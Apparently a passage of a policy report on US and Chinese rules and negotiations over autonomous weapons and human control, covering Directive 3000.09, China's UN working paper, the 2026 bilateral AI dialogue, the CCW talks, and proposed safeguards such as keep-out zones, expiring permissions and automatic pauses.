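The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Designers must build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. American officials treat what is "appropriate" as depending on the weapon and the situation, and the judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Any of the three forms of control could therefore satisfy the directive.

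The directive is stricter about testing. The military has to verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts. Testers find this last requirement hardest to meet for Chinese software. The weapon also has to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further instructions, but a jet can't ask if its communications are jammed.

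Senior US officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which a war over Taiwan would almost certainly create.

If officials had approved the American jets in the hypothetical clash, the patrol could have complied with the directive throughout, because people exercised judgement when they sent the jets out with permission to shoot, and the jets stayed within their assigned time and area. The directive would have helped if the required tests had revealed how the jets react to targeting radars.

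Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and another from December 2024 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Neither law restricts what the weapons may do, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI. Neither bill had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. Frudd also reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities.

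The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was partly about who should set limits on how the military uses AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which it argued current models were not reliable enough to run. The Pentagon insisted on permission for any lawful use. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

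The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not let a supplier impose a limit stricter than the law. No American law requires a person to approve each shot, so "any lawful use" lets the military decide whether to require it. The dispute has little direct bearing on uncrewed jets, whose software is not a language model.

American policy is firmer on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions about nuclear use. The commitment covers the information the president receives as well as the order to launch.

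### What China has said

China has published no detailed counterpart to the American directive, so outsiders know its position mainly from diplomatic papers and general statements of doctrine. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Stokes told a US congressional commission that China sees AI as central to advancing its military power (*Jacob Stokes Testimony*, 2024).

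Chinese officials also listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI in a 2021 position paper, quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* An article on the website China-US Focus warns that a battle could move too fast for human commanders, or "seduce" them, and turn an isolated incident into a military confrontation. Neither text specifies what a Chinese jet should do when its link fails.

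China's most specific proposal is a working paper it submitted to the UN weapons talks in Geneva in 2022. The paper says states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, while acceptable ones may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, and the Chinese jets in the hypothetical clash would have at most some of them.

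| Characteristic of an unacceptable weapon | Would the hypothetical Chinese jets have it? |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes, they carry missiles |
| No person intervenes at any point in carrying out the task | Arguably not, because people launched them and set their orders |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Only while jamming lasts |
| Its effects are indiscriminate | No, they are aimed at military aircraft |
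| It learns by itself and develops beyond what people expected | Not if engineers froze the software before take-off |

Critics usually read the paper as treating a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. On that reading, the ban would cover almost nothing a military would want to build, because few commanders would choose a weapon they could never call back. China could therefore support the ban and still field a drone like the FH-97A, which its maker says can carry out an attack on its own after a human operator authorises it.

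Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the security of the party and the regime as well as to international security, which gives China's leaders their own reasons to want control. That makes the promise of human control more believable for weapons that could start a war, but it is weaker evidence about whether a jammed jet may defend its formation.

### What the two governments have agreed

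The agreement on human control that Xi and Biden reached in November 2024 covers only nuclear weapons. It does not apply to an uncrewed jet carrying conventional missiles, even if the jet destroys a radar that serves nuclear forces.

Broader talks about AI restarted in May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent emphasised keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September he proposed a way for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, as Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026) reported.

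Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit later that month. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term the US government now prefers for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise nearly the same. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

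China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session, and the next was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men usually handle finance and trade, and the published descriptions of the talks do not mention uncrewed aircraft or rules for opening fire.

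It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. Neither government has published a definition of an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has explained what would be serious enough to trigger the channel or what each side would have to report. A clash between autonomous jets could qualify as an AI incident that affects national security, or it could equally be a matter for the two militaries. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described plans for the channel but did not say that it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

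The two militaries hold separate talks. At the September summit, the two governments also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A working group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and agreed that practical ways to communicate were important, but the American side gave no details of any agreement (UA.News, *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*).

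The record of the US–China military hotline is discouraging. According to UA.News, Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. This was the kind of crisis the hotline was meant for. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little.

The commitment that comes closest to covering autonomous weapons is also the vaguest. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He then put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

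Under the broader version of the promise, humans take part in every military decision that AI makes, so a jet must not choose its own target. The narrower version requires a human only for launching a major operation, which means the jet may choose its target once a person has ordered the patrol. The hypothetical clash over the strait would break only the broader promise, because people launched both patrols.

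VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. This Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, but for now the only evidence of a military commitment is one American official's recollection.

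### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, is the main forum for wider rules. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its 128 member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it will be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

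Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The UN's disarmament chief called the mandate a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

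The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. A ban on targeting people would not cover jets that shoot at other uncrewed jets. A ban on unpredictable weapons might cover them, but states would have to decide whether it applies to a jet that is predictable by itself but unpredictable when it meets the other side's jets. Existing law already covers the risk to an airliner, because it requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions, whether or not a person picks the target.

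A treaty could make certain weapons harder to justify politically even if the United States and China did not join it. It would do little to help in a crisis within the next two years.

### Proposals for the two rivals

Some proposals are meant to prevent a clash, and others to stop one from spreading. They differ in whether they could take effect within seconds and whether each government could check that the other was complying.

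| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Works at machine speed? | Could the rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel or hotline | A clash spreading after it has happened | No | Only whether someone answers |
| Incidents agreement with rules of conduct | Unforeseen interaction | Yes, if engineers write the rules into the software | Largely, by watching aircraft and radar signals |
| Wider pledge on nuclear decisions | Nuclear escalation | It has no need to | Hardly at all |
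| Moratorium on certain technical steps | Depends on the steps chosen | Yes, if states respect it | Not with present methods |
| Keep-out zones | Both dangers | Yes | Yes, by radar |
| Permission that expires | Unintended targets | Yes | No |
| Automatic pause | Unforeseen interaction | Yes | Only during a clash |

The most developed model for an incidents agreement is the Incidents at Sea accord, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and close passes between their warships. The accord required ships to keep clear of each other and barred crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. The two navies met every year to discuss violations. Horowitz bases his proposed information-sharing pact, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, on this accord.

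Sharing information alone would not have stopped the hypothetical missile exchange. The accord's ban on simulated attacks suggests a more useful rule, that outside a war neither side's uncrewed jets should switch on targeting radars in response to the other side turning towards them. Software could follow such a rule within milliseconds, and the other side's receivers would detect a violation almost as quickly.

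If the rule cut the Chinese multiplier in the feedback model from 0.9 to 0.6, the product of the two sides' multipliers would fall from 1.08 to 0.72 and disturbances would die out. The rule would not require either side to reveal its software.

The two militaries could negotiate ways to keep people able to intervene at their working-level talks on maritime safety, which they hold twice a year. In Hawaii in November 2025, they went through typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to a Reuters report relayed by 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай*. China used the statement from that meeting to condemn American operations in the Taiwan Strait. Beijing might see a rule that made American patrols safer as permission for them, and so have a reason to refuse it.

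A hotline is too slow to affect the first shots, but it could help in the hours afterwards, especially if each side sent radar recordings to support its explanation. Trump's attitude makes such openness less likely. He said after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up", because he believes the United States is ahead in AI.

Other proposals start with the nuclear pledge. Breaking Defense (2025) published a call to extend it to other nuclear powers and work out how to implement and verify it. CNAS (2026) proposed moving the subject to working-level talks between experts. Both would be worthwhile, but they address the last stage of escalation, when leaders have minutes or hours, and would not keep the jets from starting it.

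Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, gives an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI. In an earlier joint publication, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposed that the two sides build a hierarchy of risks. Her Chinese counterpart, Xiao, called this a constructive starting point.

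A ranking of risks cannot help people intervene at machine speed, and it would give the two governments nothing to verify. But it could give them an agreed idea of which events are serious enough to report, which the incident channel lacks. An autonomous jet that fires without an order would presumably rank near the top.

Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. According to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, he told an audience in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now and that the United States and China should take up the idea of a moratorium. It would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI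 has no test comparable to the one inspectors used under a 1987 missile treaty, when they measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same.

Two jets that look identical can carry different software. Even if Chinese inspectors could read and understand an American jet's program, technicians could replace the program that night. An agreement about what jets do in the air is easier to check than one about what their software can do.

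### Limits inside the weapon

Keep-out zones are the simplest kind of limit, and each side can watch the other's aircraft on radar to see whether they respect one. A zone between two patrols also buys time. To guarantee people five minutes at a closing speed of 600 metres per second, it would have to be

$$600\times300=180{,}000\text{ metres}$$

or 180 kilometres wide, roughly the average width of the Taiwan Strait. A smaller zone would still help, and slower drones would need less room. But China rejects the median line that once kept the two sides' aircraft apart in the strait, and its aircraft cross it regularly. A zone drawn around a civil airport or an early-warning radar asks less of either side.

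Giving a jet permission to attack that expires limits how long it can act on old orders. If there is a 12% chance per hour that a ceasefire begins or an airliner strays into the area, a one-hour permission has a 12% chance of going out of date before it ends, while a ten-minute one has a chance of about 2%. But jamming can block the renewal, which disarms the jet within ten minutes, and an enemy who knew this would jam and wait. Outsiders also can't see the time limit in the software, so a government would get little credit from its rival for installing one.

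An automatic pause would make jets stop firing for, say, a minute after a first exchange of shots. The pause that ended the 2010 market crash bound every trader, but here each side has to decide whether to trust the other. Suppose both sides lose nothing if both pause and three jets each if both keep firing. If only one pauses, it loses four jets and the other side loses one. When a side thinks the other will pause with probability $q$, pausing is better if

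$$-4(1-q)>-q-3(1-q)$$

which holds when $q$ is above one half. A pause can therefore work if each side is fairly confident that the other has built one in. Jets could make theirs visible by switching off their targeting radars and turning away, provided the two governments had agreed beforehand what that meant.

The calculation assumes that neither side gains anything by destroying the other's jets. This is reasonable in a crisis that both want to end, but once a war has begun, destroying enemy jets is the aim. If a side gained the value of one jet by firing on a pausing opponent, instead of losing that much, firing would be the better choice whatever the opponent did. Automatic pauses are therefore a plausible safeguard for patrols before a war but close to useless during one.

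A cap on the missiles a jet may fire without new permission is more likely to survive the start of a war than a limit that requires an agreement, because an air force can impose the cap on its own aircraft. The drawback is that a jet whose communications link stays down would return with unused missiles, and commanders would have to accept this even in the battles where they most needed those missiles fired.
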